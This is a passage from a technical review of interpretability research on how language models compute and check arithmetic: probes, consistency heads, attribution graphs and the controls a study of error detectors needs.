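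Some mistakes also seem to arise while the model is writing. In several examples where Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probe had returned the correct value at an earlier token. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model may confuse computed digits with digits copied from the input, but they did not test this.

The required answer format changes how much a model works out while reading the question. When Qwen2.5-7B had to give the final answer immediately, without steps, that answer could be decoded with 40.8 per cent accuracy while the model read the question and 80.7 per cent once the output had begun. The model itself answered correctly 77.8 per cent of the time in this setting.

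### Multi-step problems and bare sums

If a model has not worked out its answer by the time it finishes reading a two-step problem with single digits, it is unlikely to have done so for a longer problem from GSM8K or MATH. A question-only probe on these longer problems is therefore probably estimating how hard the problem is, or how often the model succeeds on similar problems, rather than comparing the model's answer with the true one.

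A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of a question gives every attempt at that question the same score, because the state is the same each time. If a model answers the question five times and gets it right three times, the score cannot identify the two wrong answers. It can still be used to decide whether to send the question to a calculator or a stronger model.

A bare sum is different because the model can compute the answer at the end of the question itself. Kumar and colleagues arranged this by ending every prompt with an equals sign and choosing only problems whose answer is a single token. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that a variety of models, across a variety of arithmetic expressions, follow the pattern already seen in Llama 3 8B, doing the calculation late and only at the last token. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives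 more direct evidence that the operands reach that token. It decoded what attention adds there, and both operands appeared as the top prediction in 45 to 49 per cent of queries.

In the late layers, a question-only probe on a bare sum may detect the calculation, much as the equals-sign probes do. In the layers before the operands arrive, it can only detect something more general, such as the operation or the size of the numbers. Comparing the two groups of layers on sums of equal difficulty would show how much the calculation adds to the probe's accuracy. Sun and colleagues' experiment does not provide this comparison, because their model restated the sum before reaching the equals sign where they placed their probes.

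None of these studies tested question-only probes on long bare sums. The longest operands used by Kadavath and colleagues had five digits, and mixing lengths makes prediction easier. A useful test would check whether a probe can predict which sums the model will get wrong when all of them have the same length, say 30 digits. The probe would have to predict errors better than a count of the close carries, since each one raises the risk of an error and a short program can count them from the question alone.

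Research on tool use comes close to this test. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) trained a predictor of whether a model needs a calculator and evaluated it on large-digit multiplication and other tasks. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used the hidden states at the last token before the reply to predict whether a tool was necessary, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. But recognising that a task needs a tool is easier than finding the few arithmetic problems a model will get wrong among many that look equally hard.

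## Tracing the circuits that compute and check a sum

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. To learn what the model does use, researchers change something inside it and see whether the output changes. With enough of these changes, they can trace a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) traced the circuits that small models use to check a sum that is already written down. Zhao and colleagues used tracing to tell correct steps from incorrect ones in a model's own chain of thought.

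### Patching, transcoders and attribution graphs

Yan used a form of activation patching to overwrite hidden states in Llama 3 8B. The method can also test a single component. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a correct and an incorrect sum, and copy the component's activations from the first run into the second. If this moves the output towards the first prompt's output, the component helps cause the difference between the two outputs.

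Patching every connection separately would take too long, since even the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 has about 1.6 million of them for each token in the prompt. Bertolazzi and colleagues used a shortcut called edge attribution patching, which estimates each effect as

effect ≈ (*z*₁ − *z*₂) · ∂*P*/∂*z*

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the activations on the two prompts, and *P* measures the output, for example as the gap between the scores for "valid" and "invalid". The derivative, calculated on the second prompt, gives the change in *P* per unit for a small change in *z*. Estimating the effect of every connection takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation also used in training. The estimates are approximate because the formula assumes that a large change has the same effect per unit as a small one.

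Patching shows which components matter but not what they represent. A transcoder helps with the second question. It is a network trained to imitate one of the model's feed-forward blocks using only a few of its many features at a time. Zhao and colleagues' transcoders have 131,072 features per layer, of which at most 128 are active for any token. Because so few are active, a single feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as multiplication.

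Researchers can replace the model's original blocks with transcoders and draw an attribution graph of how the model arrived at its next token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the nodes of such graphs as the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens. Each arrow's weight measures how much one node contributes to another.

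### How small models judge a written sum

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on short word problems with written solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The prompt ended with "The above reasoning is", which the model had to complete with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". Each problem added two single-digit numbers with a two-digit sum. In the wrong solutions, a different number from 10 to 19 replaced either the result of the sum or the final answer.

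The researchers paired each wrong solution with a correct one, using eight problem templates and 6,000 pairs per template for each type of error. For each template and error type, they added connections in order of estimated effect until the circuit reproduced 99 to 101 per cent of the full model's gap in scores. Each circuit contained about 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

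The circuits for the two types of error overlapped heavily. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the circuits that worked across templates had 245 connections for a wrong result and 53 for a wrong final answer. They shared 49 connections, which alone reproduced about 80 per cent of the gap. Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the final answer. The overlap makes sense if the model checks the result by comparing the two written numbers, because both errors make them differ. It would be surprising if the model added 5 and 8 again, since only one of the two errors is in the sum.

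These circuits come only from pairs that the models judged correctly, so they may not explain the models' mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task that requires choosing between two names. When they switched off the rest of the model using one standard method, the circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of its right answers but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. Adding 63 omitted pieces to one circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent. They could not run a useful test on addition because the benchmark's test problems produced only seven errors.

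### Consistency heads

Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore needed separate evidence about failures, which they found in individual attention heads. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, and each head moves information between tokens in its own way. One head in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B links the digits of the final answer to matching digits in the result of the sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues call heads like this consistency heads and found several in every model they studied.

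In "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", the head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. Every number in the test lies between 10 and 19, so the first digits always match and only the second digits can reveal an error. In "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", both pairs of digits match, and the head responds as it does to a correct solution.

If the models rely on this comparison, they should miss errors that appear in both places. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

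| Model | Wrong result only | Wrong final answer only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

A pair counts only if the model rejects the wrong solution and accepts the correct one, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored below that because it accepted most of the repeated errors as valid. The version trained for mathematics was nearly perfect on single errors but the worst of the four models on repeated ones, so its high scores on single errors are not evidence that it checked the addition.

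A model is also likely to repeat its own errors. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on GSM8K problems, which they solved in writing. When the models got a problem wrong, their final answer still matched the last number in their working 90.5 to 95.7 per cent of the time. So a model that miscalculates 5 + 8 as 16 will usually go on to write that Jane has 16 apples, leaving no inconsistency for a consistency head to detect.

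To test whether the consistency heads influence the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues took solutions with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of a few of these heads with patterns from solutions in which only the result was wrong. They changed six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and between two and six in the other three models. All four models became significantly better at detecting repeated errors.

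This is good evidence that the heads can control the verdict, but weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute, because the researchers also multiplied the new attention patterns by 3.1 to 3.4. Attention weights normally add up to 1, so the later layers received a much stronger signal from these heads than in an ordinary run.

### Checking before the right result is ready

The models could do the additions they failed to check. When Bertolazzi and colleagues cut the same prompts off at the equals sign, all four models gave the right result every time. The circuits for this calculation were mostly in the higher layers, while the consistency heads were lower, in layers 12 and 13 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

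The researchers then trained linear probes to read the correct result from solutions with a repeated error. The probes became accurate only in the higher layers, so Qwen2.5-1.5B compares the two written numbers before the correct result is fully available.

Reading further does not solve the problem, because attention in layer 12 can only use what earlier tokens contained after layer 11. If the model works out the correct digit in layer 22, attention at later tokens can use it from layer 23 onwards but never in layer 12. The digit can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it down, since every token in the text passes through all the layers. Here the text contains 16, so the lower layers receive the wrong number.

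Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by moving the missing information to an earlier layer. They took Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden state after layer 22 at the first digit of the written result and added it to the state after layer 1 at the second digit. In "5 + 8 = 16", the model predicts at the token 1 that the next digit should be 3. Adding the state from the 1 to the state at the 6 combines the predicted digit with the written digit before the model checks the sum.

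Accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81 per cent. If this means percentage points, accuracy rose from 12 to about 93 per cent. Accuracy on solutions with only a wrong result did not fall much, so the added state did not simply overwrite what the model needed for its usual comparison.

The model computed the added state before reading the 6, so that state cannot contain a record of the mismatch itself. A general disturbance that made the model reject everything would not raise the score, provided the researchers made the same change to the correct solution in each pair. Most likely, the lower layers lacked the expected digit and could use it once they had it.

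This account fits the other models less well. Similar changes produced large gains in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3 Mini but a smaller one in Llama 3.2 3B, where the researchers moved the state from layer 16 to layer 2. They attribute the difference to the simplicity of their method. Tokenization may also contribute, since Llama represents the number 16 as a single token and has no separate position for the second digit.

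If timing explains the failures, models that work out the result earlier should detect more repeated errors. Phi-3 Mini fits this prediction, since its probes were already fairly accurate in the middle layers and it detected by far the most repeated errors. But the probes for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were also moderately accurate there, and that model detected the fewest. Having the result in time is therefore not enough for a proper check, though it may be necessary.

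The five layers after layer 22 in Qwen2.5-1.5B could in principle compare the predicted digit with the written one, so timing does not rule out such a check either. The model seems not to have learned to do this, perhaps because comparing the written numbers was enough in most of its training text.

### From written errors to errors in progress

In all these experiments, the researchers inserted the errors into the text themselves. The probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B instead read hidden states just before the model wrote its own wrong digit. At that point the text does not yet contain two answers to compare, so those probes cannot be detecting consistency heads. The sums in the inserted-error experiments were also far easier than the ones the probed models got wrong. A model that can always add 5 and 8 has a correct result to check against, but it may not have one for a long sum with an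 uncertain carry.

Even so, the work on timing suggests why a model might not act on a signal that a probe can read. A researcher can place a probe at any layer and train it for a single purpose, but the model can use the same information only if a later component reads it in the right form. In Qwen3-4B, the true digit became readable only late in the network, so any check in the lower or middle layers would come too early. Once the model has written the wrong digit, the lower layers receive that digit at the next step.

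Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a related gap in longer calculations. They planted errors in the written steps of arithmetic problems, for example by adding one to a result or replacing a multiplication with an addition, and let five variants of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters continue from there. Linear probes distinguished contexts with and without an error at an AUROC above 0.98 in every variant. The same probes were close to chance at predicting which errors would lead to a wrong final answer.

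The problems, wording and number of steps were the same with and without the error, so the probes cannot have relied on the difficulty of the question. They could still have relied on an unusual number or unit. Goel and colleagues therefore tested the probes on types of error they had not been trained on, and report that detection did not depend on the cues of any one type. The presence of the signal the probes detected did not determine whether the model recovered from the error.

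Liu's experiments show more directly that a model can fail to use a calculation it is able to do. Liu took problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B had solved, kept the right steps in its written solution and replaced the final result with a wrong number. The model then copied the wrong number in 92.4 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in the other 7.6 per cent. When Liu removed the result and left the earlier steps, accuracy rose to 39.9 per cent, so the model could finish many of these calculations but usually didn't when there was a number to copy.

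The effect was weaker in the other two small models, where removing the result brought accuracy to 18.3 and 5.8 per cent. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were also more selective, copying an unfamiliar wrong number at most 30 per cent of the time. Reliance on written numbers may therefore decline as models grow, so the results for the smallest models may not hold for much larger ones.

### Classifying steps by their attribution graphs

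Zhao and colleagues studied mistakes that the model made itself. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, tests whether the attribution graphs of wrong steps differ from those of right ones. It has four stages:

1. Train a transcoder for every feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and put the transcoders in place of the blocks.
2. Draw an attribution graph for each step in the model's chain of thought, starting from the last token of the step.
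3. Keep the parts of the graph that account for most of the influence on the output, typically 80 per cent, and summarise them in a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly, and how densely they are connected.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the step is correct. The main results use gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

The arithmetic problems were expressions with 3 to 10 additions, subtractions and multiplications of single-digit numbers. The model got 94.8 per cent of the shortest expressions right but only 52.8 per cent of the longest. A larger Llama model and a program both labelled each step, and the researchers kept only the steps where the two labels matched. They also dropped everything after the first mistake in a solution. This left 155,434 steps, 1.2 per cent of them wrong. Requiring the labels to match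 probably made the task somewhat easier, because it removed the ambiguous steps.

On these steps the classifier had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best other method, which used only the model's output scores. On GSM8K word problems, where 6.6 per cent of steps were wrong, the AUROCs were 0.702 and 0.626. The classifiers trained on averaged hidden states, described earlier, were near chance on both.

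An AUROC of 0.925 can still mean many false alarms when errors are rare. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong arithmetic steps, the method also had to flag 37.1 per cent of the right ones. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms, so only 3 per cent of its warnings would be correct. On GSM8K, catching 95 per cent of the wrong steps required flagging 79.6 per cent of the right ones.

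The overlap between the two groups helps explain this. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the graph measurements to two dimensions, the wrong steps fell within the area covered by correct ones, but some correct steps fell in an area with no errors. The method may therefore be better at confirming that some steps are correct than at identifying wrong ones.

### Before and after the step

For their main results, Zhao and colleagues drew graphs after the model had written the step, including its result. They also drew graphs at the last token before each step. With these earlier graphs, the AUROC on arithmetic fell to 0.860, so most of the signal was present before the model wrote the step. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.703 before the step and 0.702 after it.

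A graph drawn that early cannot show how the model calculates a result several tokens later. It could show that the model is about to choose the wrong operation, or that the remaining expression is complicated. Difficulty is unlikely to explain everything, because the method in its usual form kept its advantage over the other methods when the researchers compared expressions of the same length. But this comparison did not separate easier steps from harder ones within an expression.

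### Which parts of the graph matter

To see what the classifier relied on, Zhao and colleagues removed one group of measurements at a time. The last column gives the percentage of right steps flagged when the method catches 95 per cent of the errors:

| Measurements | AUROC | Right steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.925 | 37.1 |
| Without influence and activation of individual nodes | 0.883 | 49.1 |
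| Without overall statistics, such as node counts and output probability | 0.896 | 44.5 |
| Without the pattern of connections | 0.909 | 39.2 |

No group was essential, so the groups must contain much of the same information. The pattern of connections between features was the least useful to the classifier, behind how strongly the features were active and how much they influenced the output. This fits poorly with the idea that errors leave a distinctive structure in the graph.

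The signs of error also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic expressions had an AUROC of only 0.570 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K had 0.551 on the expressions. A classifier trained on both, and on a set of true-or-false logic problems, had 0.905 on the expressions and 0.706 on GSM8K, close to the results of separate training. One classifier can therefore learn several kinds of error, but it needs examples of each.

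Transfer is a bigger problem here than for Sun and colleagues' detectors, which carried over well from bare sums to structured word problems. The tasks are not directly comparable, though, because Sun and colleagues' detectors always detected wrong sums, while a wrong step in GSM8K may involve a misread question or an unsuitable operation. The labels in Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic data also don't distinguish a wrong result from a right result for the wrong operation.

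### Repairing a step by changing one feature

Two repairs by Zhao and colleagues show how a graph can point to the cause of an error. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After working out the inner bracket, it multiplied too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. The researchers set that feature to zero and let the model continue from the same place:

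| Step | Original | With the feature switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 2 | 7 × 14 = 98 | 14 + 7 = 21 |
| 3 | 98 + 7 = 105 | 7 × 21 = 147 |

The mistake is in the order of operations. The arithmetic in every line of the original column is correct, including the product of 7 and 14 and all the carries.

The second repair went in the opposite direction, strengthening a multiplication feature. For −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model had correctly reached 41 but then treated the minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and wrote −1 − 41 = −42. With the feature strengthened, it wrote −1 × 41 = −41. This too changed which operation the model chose, not how it calculated the result.

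Both repairs show that the features affect what the model writes, but the first does not prove that the error began in the feature. An earlier component could have processed the brackets incorrectly and activated the feature. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the choice of the next token, so switching it off may only have made the word "Multiply" less likely, leaving adding 7 as the obvious alternative.

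The researchers also had to know what each error was before choosing how to fix it, since one required less multiplication and the other more. They describe the repairs as a proof of concept and do not report how often similar changes would introduce errors into correct steps.

### Tracing a wrong digit

A miscalculated digit may be harder to trace than a wrongly chosen operation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined failures by small Qwen3 models on several benchmarks, using graphs that treat each hidden state as a single node. The influence of the input tokens alone could explain most failures on instruction-following, coding and agent tasks. On competition mathematics, a substantial share of failures remained unexplained even with the graphs.

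In one example, the smallest model wrote that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4, then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining this error would require tracing individual neurons through the calculation of the power. Explaining a wrong carry would probably require similar detail, because two neighbouring digits can depend on the same tokens and differ only in a small part of the hidden state.

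Tan and colleagues point out that activation patching is also easier with artificial errors than with real ones, because it requires a matching prompt on which the model behaves differently. Bertolazzi and colleagues could produce thousands of such pairs from templates. With a real carry error, changing an operand so that the model answers correctly may also change the raw sums and several other carries.

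The amount of computing required is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 32 high-end graphics processors, and every step needs its own graph. They say the method takes orders of magnitude more computing than methods based on outputs or hidden states, and they present it as a research tool rather than a verifier for routine use. Someone also has to interpret the graphs. *ADAG* (2026) automates that work with a language model and calls this automation necessary for practical use. Each model also needs its own transcoder. Zhao and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 8B, so it is unknown whether the same signs of error appear in larger models.

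## What else the probes might be reading

A detector with 90 per cent accuracy has found some difference between the hidden states behind right and wrong answers, but its accuracy does not show what that difference is. There are at least four possible explanations: the model may have computed two conflicting answers, it may be unsure which digit to write, the sum may be hard, or the text may have some surface feature that tends to accompany errors. Only in the first case would the model have a right answer it could use instead. A hard sum is recognisable from the numbers alone, without a probe.

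### Four explanations and how to separate them

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between two answers | On wrong answers, the probe finds the true digit more often than the output scores do | Right and wrong attempts at the same sum |
| Low confidence in the output | The detector misses errors to which the model gives a high probability | Output probabilities at the same token |
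| Difficulty of the sum | The detector also flags right answers to hard sums | A formula that uses only the operands |
| Surface features of the text | The signal appears in early layers and fades when the wording changes | A classifier that uses only the text, and a test on a new format |

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same sum is the strictest of these controls, because the operands, and so the difficulty, are identical. Changing the worked examples in the prompt would help to produce such attempts. Sampling several answers to one prompt would not, because the hidden state before the first digit stays the same. Sun and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B with zero, one and two examples, and it got 98.3, 98.5 and 98.6 per cent of the sums right. Sums that it got right with one prompt and wrong with another would make a suitable test set, if each prompt supplied equal numbers of right and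 wrong answers. The researchers compared only the detectors' overall accuracy across the three prompts.

Low confidence is harder to distinguish from a conflict between two computed answers, because such a conflict would also lower the model's confidence. A probe can detect that the model is close to choosing either of two digits without having any information about which is right. Wen and colleagues interpret their correctness probe in much this way, as a detector of states near the border between two digits. One way to separate the two explanations is to compare a truth probe's answer with the model's second choice. When most errors are off by one, the second choice will often be the true digit, so the probe has to recover the true digit more often than the second choice does to be evidence of more than low confidence.

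Surface features are an unlikely explanation for bare sums, since every prompt has the same wording. The operand test by Sun and colleagues also counts against them, because the signal appeared only in the later layers. But the probes could still be reading how difficult a sum is. Once the model has added the tens column, a total of 9 may be readable in the hidden state, and that alone identifies the sum as hard.

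### A baseline that sees only the operands

If errors cluster where digits fall just short of producing a carry, a short formula can predict many of them from the operands. For two three-digit numbers, the simplest formula predicts an error whenever the tens digits add up to 9, the case that Baeumel and colleagues identified as difficult, regardless of the other digits.

About 10 per cent of the three-digit sums with a total below 1,000 meet this condition. If all of Gemma 2 2B's errors were among them, a rule that flags these sums would catch every error and wrongly flag about 9 per cent of the right answers. On balanced data, its accuracy would be about 95 per cent, as good as the best detectors that Sun and colleagues trained on hidden states. If only 80 per cent of the errors were among these sums, its accuracy would be about 85 per cent.

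The real share is unknown because Sun and colleagues compare their detectors only with a baseline that always guesses the more common class. It is probably below 100 per cent, at least in word problems. In the flour problem that Gemma answered with 2,745, the tens digits never add up to 9, whatever order you add the four amounts in.

For sums of three numbers, the noise model fitted to Qwen3-4B's errors provides a score for detecting them, the distance of the carry potential from the nearest whole number. In theory, this score detects errors on balanced data with 91 per cent accuracy, the same as an ideal detector that reads Qwen3-4B's own noisy estimate of the potential.

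The noise model predicts this match. A carry error happens when a whole number lies between the true potential and the estimate, and a detector does equally well with either value. Under this model, even a probe that read the language model's internal estimate perfectly would only tie with a formula that uses no internal signals.

Comparing two separate scores is therefore not enough. Researchers should also test whether adding the probe's score to the formula improves the prediction. It would if the probe reads the model's estimate, which depends on the noise in the particular run, but not if the probe tracks only difficulty.

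The correctness probe on Qwen3-4B reached 82.41 per cent, below the formula's theoretical 91 per cent. Wen and colleagues do not list the formula's accuracy beside the probe's, although they had already calculated every carry potential. The formula might do worse on their data than in theory, since the model made more errors than a noise level of 0.05 implies.

In longer sums of two numbers, the count of close carries also predicts errors. If the model has a 2 per cent chance of getting each close carry wrong, the share of wrong answers rises from 4 per cent with two close carries to 45 per cent with 30. Ranking sums by this count requires no fitting, because the order is the same for any failure rate. The length of the numbers would also help predict GPT-5's errors, because GPT-5 is more accurate when the length is a multiple of three.

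Bie et al. and Baeumel et al. showed that operands predict errors, but neither group compared those predictions with an error-detecting probe's. The studies that trained the detectors, by Sun, Wen and Zhao and colleagues, report no operands-only baseline. It is therefore unknown how much of their detectors' accuracy comes from recognising hard sums.

### Two results that seem to clash

The evidence on hidden-state probes also looks inconsistent. Detectors on Gemma 2 2B exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, yet Zhao and colleagues obtained an AUROC of only 0.54 from logistic and MLP probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The two experiments differ in several ways:

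| | Gemma 2 2B, bare sums | Llama 3.1 8B, written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | At the equals sign, before the result | Average over the whole step, including the result |
| Type of error | Wrong hundreds digit | Any wrong step, including a wrong choice of operation |
| Share of wrong answers | 50 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| Wrong answers used in training | About 280 | About 1,500 |
| Result | Accuracy of 90 to 95 per cent | AUROC of 0.54 |

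The gap between 90 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.54 remains large when both results are converted to the same measure. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, 90 per cent accuracy on balanced data corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965, and an AUROC of 0.54 corresponds to an accuracy of about 53 per cent. Chance does not explain the gap either, because with some 370 wrong steps in the test set, the margin of error on the AUROC is only about 0.03.

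The balance of right and wrong answers is an unlikely cause, since AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. Rare errors can make a probe harder to train, but the Llama probes had about five times as many examples of wrong answers as the Gemma probes.

Averaging could explain much more. A step such as "Multiply 7 by the result: 7 * 14 = 98" has roughly 15 tokens, so the state at the equals sign is only a fifteenth of the average. If the other tokens add independent noise of the same size, the separation between right and wrong steps shrinks by a factor of √15, and an AUROC of 0.965 falls to about 0.68. Zhao and colleagues also tried the last token of the step instead of the average, which did slightly worse. But that token comes after the result, so this did not test the position that worked in Gemma.

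The type of error probably matters too. The step quoted above is wrong only in its order of operations, so a probe trained to detect two conflicting digits would not flag it. The labels do not show how many of the wrong steps were like this.

In Gemma's free-form reasoning, the probes still read the token just before the result, and every step was an addition, but the best detector fell to 72 per cent, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80. Ordinary prose therefore accounts for part of the gap. The position and type of error are the most likely causes of the rest, and the difference between the two models may also contribute.

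The strongest baseline on Llama suggests that the probes themselves performed poorly. It was an energy score, calculated from the model's output scores *s* at the last token of the step:

energy = −log Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ)

This score had an AUROC of 0.76. The output scores are computed directly from the final hidden state, so that state contained a much better signal than the probes extracted. The AUROC of 0.54 therefore measures how well those particular probes worked, and does not show that the hidden states lack information about errors.

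The energy score also does not show that the signal is low confidence, because adding the same amount to every output score changes the energy without changing the probabilities. The direct measures of confidence did worse, at 0.62 for the highest probability and 0.60 for entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Energy might instead reflect the kind of step, such as a multiplication or a restatement of the expression. Zhao and colleagues took these measures at the end of the step, so they did not test the model's confidence in the digits of the result.

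One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers could use a program to divide the wrong steps into those with a false equation, such as 14 + 7 = 22, and those with a true equation that does not belong at that step, then score probes at the equals sign on each group. If the probes were accurate only on the false equations, that would mean the two studies mostly detected different things.

### Rare errors and false alarms

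A balanced test also hides how a detector would perform in use. Let *t* be the share of errors it catches, *f* the share of right answers it flags, and *b* the base rate. Then

false alarms per real error caught = (*f*/*t*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*

Take 10,000 steps, of which 1 per cent are wrong, and a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time on both classes. It catches 90 of the 100 errors and flags 990 of the 9,900 right steps, which makes 11 false alarms for every real error. Other combinations give these ratios:

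| Accuracy on both classes | 1 per cent wrong | 5 per cent wrong | 14 per cent wrong | 50 per cent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 per cent | 39 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| 82 per cent | 22 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| 90 per cent | 11 | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 95 per cent | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 99 per cent | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Gemma's three-digit sums belong in the first column, and the individual digits of Qwen3-4B's long sums belong in the third. An 82 per cent detector on Qwen3-4B would therefore raise fewer false alarms per error than a 95 per cent detector on Gemma. If 1 per cent of answers are wrong and a detector catches 90 per cent of them, it can flag at most 0.9 per cent of the right answers for half of its warnings to be correct.

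Average precision takes the base rate into account. It is roughly the share of warnings that are correct, averaged over all cut-offs. Random guessing scores the base rate, which was 1.2 per cent on the arithmetic steps Zhao and colleagues studied. The MLP probe scored 1.3 per cent, the logistic probe 1.5, the energy score 5.6 and circuit-based verification 28.9.

### When a probe detects the format

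Outside arithmetic, a probe can be perfectly accurate because it detects the format of a task rather than the reasoning involved. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 750 tasks, 250 from each of three benchmarks intended to test deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). A logistic probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the intended type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy.

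The researchers then used a regression to predict the hidden states from each task's benchmark, number of answer options and response length. They subtracted the predicted states and retrained the probe on what was left. Its accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

This experiment shows less than the paper's title suggests. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the benchmark also removed the label, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. The experiment does show that the original 100 per cent accuracy was not evidence for such a representation. A steering test also suggested this, but not conclusively. Steering along the direction between two types recovered 40.0 per cent accuracy, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random directions, five of which did at least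 as well as the chosen one.

Three-digit sums in a fixed template do not have this flaw, because no feature of the format coincides with a wrong answer. Written solutions are more vulnerable to it. On GSM8K, the probes that Zhao and colleagues trained worked best at layer 0, with an AUROC of about 0.56. At that layer, each token's vector does not yet depend on its context, so an average of those vectors indicates little more than which tokens the step contains.

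### When text and length do nearly as well

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) make a stricter comparison in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They sampled 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before evaluating any probe, they decided to count it as using hidden information only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 higher than that of the best baseline without hidden states. They also kept all solutions to a given problem together in either the training or the test data.

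The main probe, a small transformer, read the hidden states of layers 23 and 24 at every step and predicted whether the final answer was right. The baseline used only 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked or retraced its work.

| AUROC for a right or wrong final answer | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features only | 0.778 | 0.773 |
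| Probe after controls | 0.729 | 0.722 |

The controls removed the influence of solution length, problem difficulty, problem source and two features of the answer. The probe beat the text baseline by less than the required margin. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the probe did contain some information that those features lacked.

Subhnil and colleagues then restarted the model from many points in each wrong solution to find the step from which it almost never reached the right answer again. A probe trained to find this step in the 4B model came within two steps of it in 46.3 per cent of 2,289 solutions. A rule that always picked a point a fixed fraction of the way through scored 46.9 per cent, and the probe did not beat it in any of ten runs. An average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only in one of two versions.

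The failure to locate the step is weaker evidence than the comparison with text features. Because of an alignment problem, the researchers often took hidden states from too early in the text. For about half of the solutions, the state meant for the final step came from an earlier step. The step labels are also noisy because they rest on 4 to 16 restarts at each point.

They also compared wrong solutions that a single step had ruined with wrong solutions the model could still have rescued. In the 8B model, the main probe usually rated the ruined ones as more likely to be right, while a probe trained mainly on how often the model recovered tended to rate the rescuable ones higher. Both probes used the same layers, so a probe's output can depend heavily on how it was trained, even when the information available to it is the same.

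### Minimum controls

A convincing study of an arithmetic error detector would include at least these controls:

- **Operands:** a predictor based on length, close carries and distance from a carry boundary, fitted on the same training sums. The study should report how much the probe adds to it, with the required margin fixed in advance.
- **Output:** the model's probabilities at the same token, and its second choice as a guess at the true digit.
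- **Text:** a classifier that sees only the prompt and any written steps, and a test on a format absent from training.
- **Matched sums:** right and wrong answers to the same sum under different prompts, or at least to sums of equal difficulty.
- **Separate data:** no sum in both the training and test sets, counting 327 + 471 and 471 + 327 as the same sum.
- **Errors alone:** the truth probe's accuracy on the answers that the model got wrong.
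- **Natural base rate:** the number of false alarms per error caught when errors are as rare as in ordinary use.
- **Enough test sums:** if two detectors disagree on 10 per cent of cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 2 percentage points with 240 sums and 0.7 with 2,000. Gemma's 3,329 errors would be enough for the larger test.

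## Trials of correction and abstention

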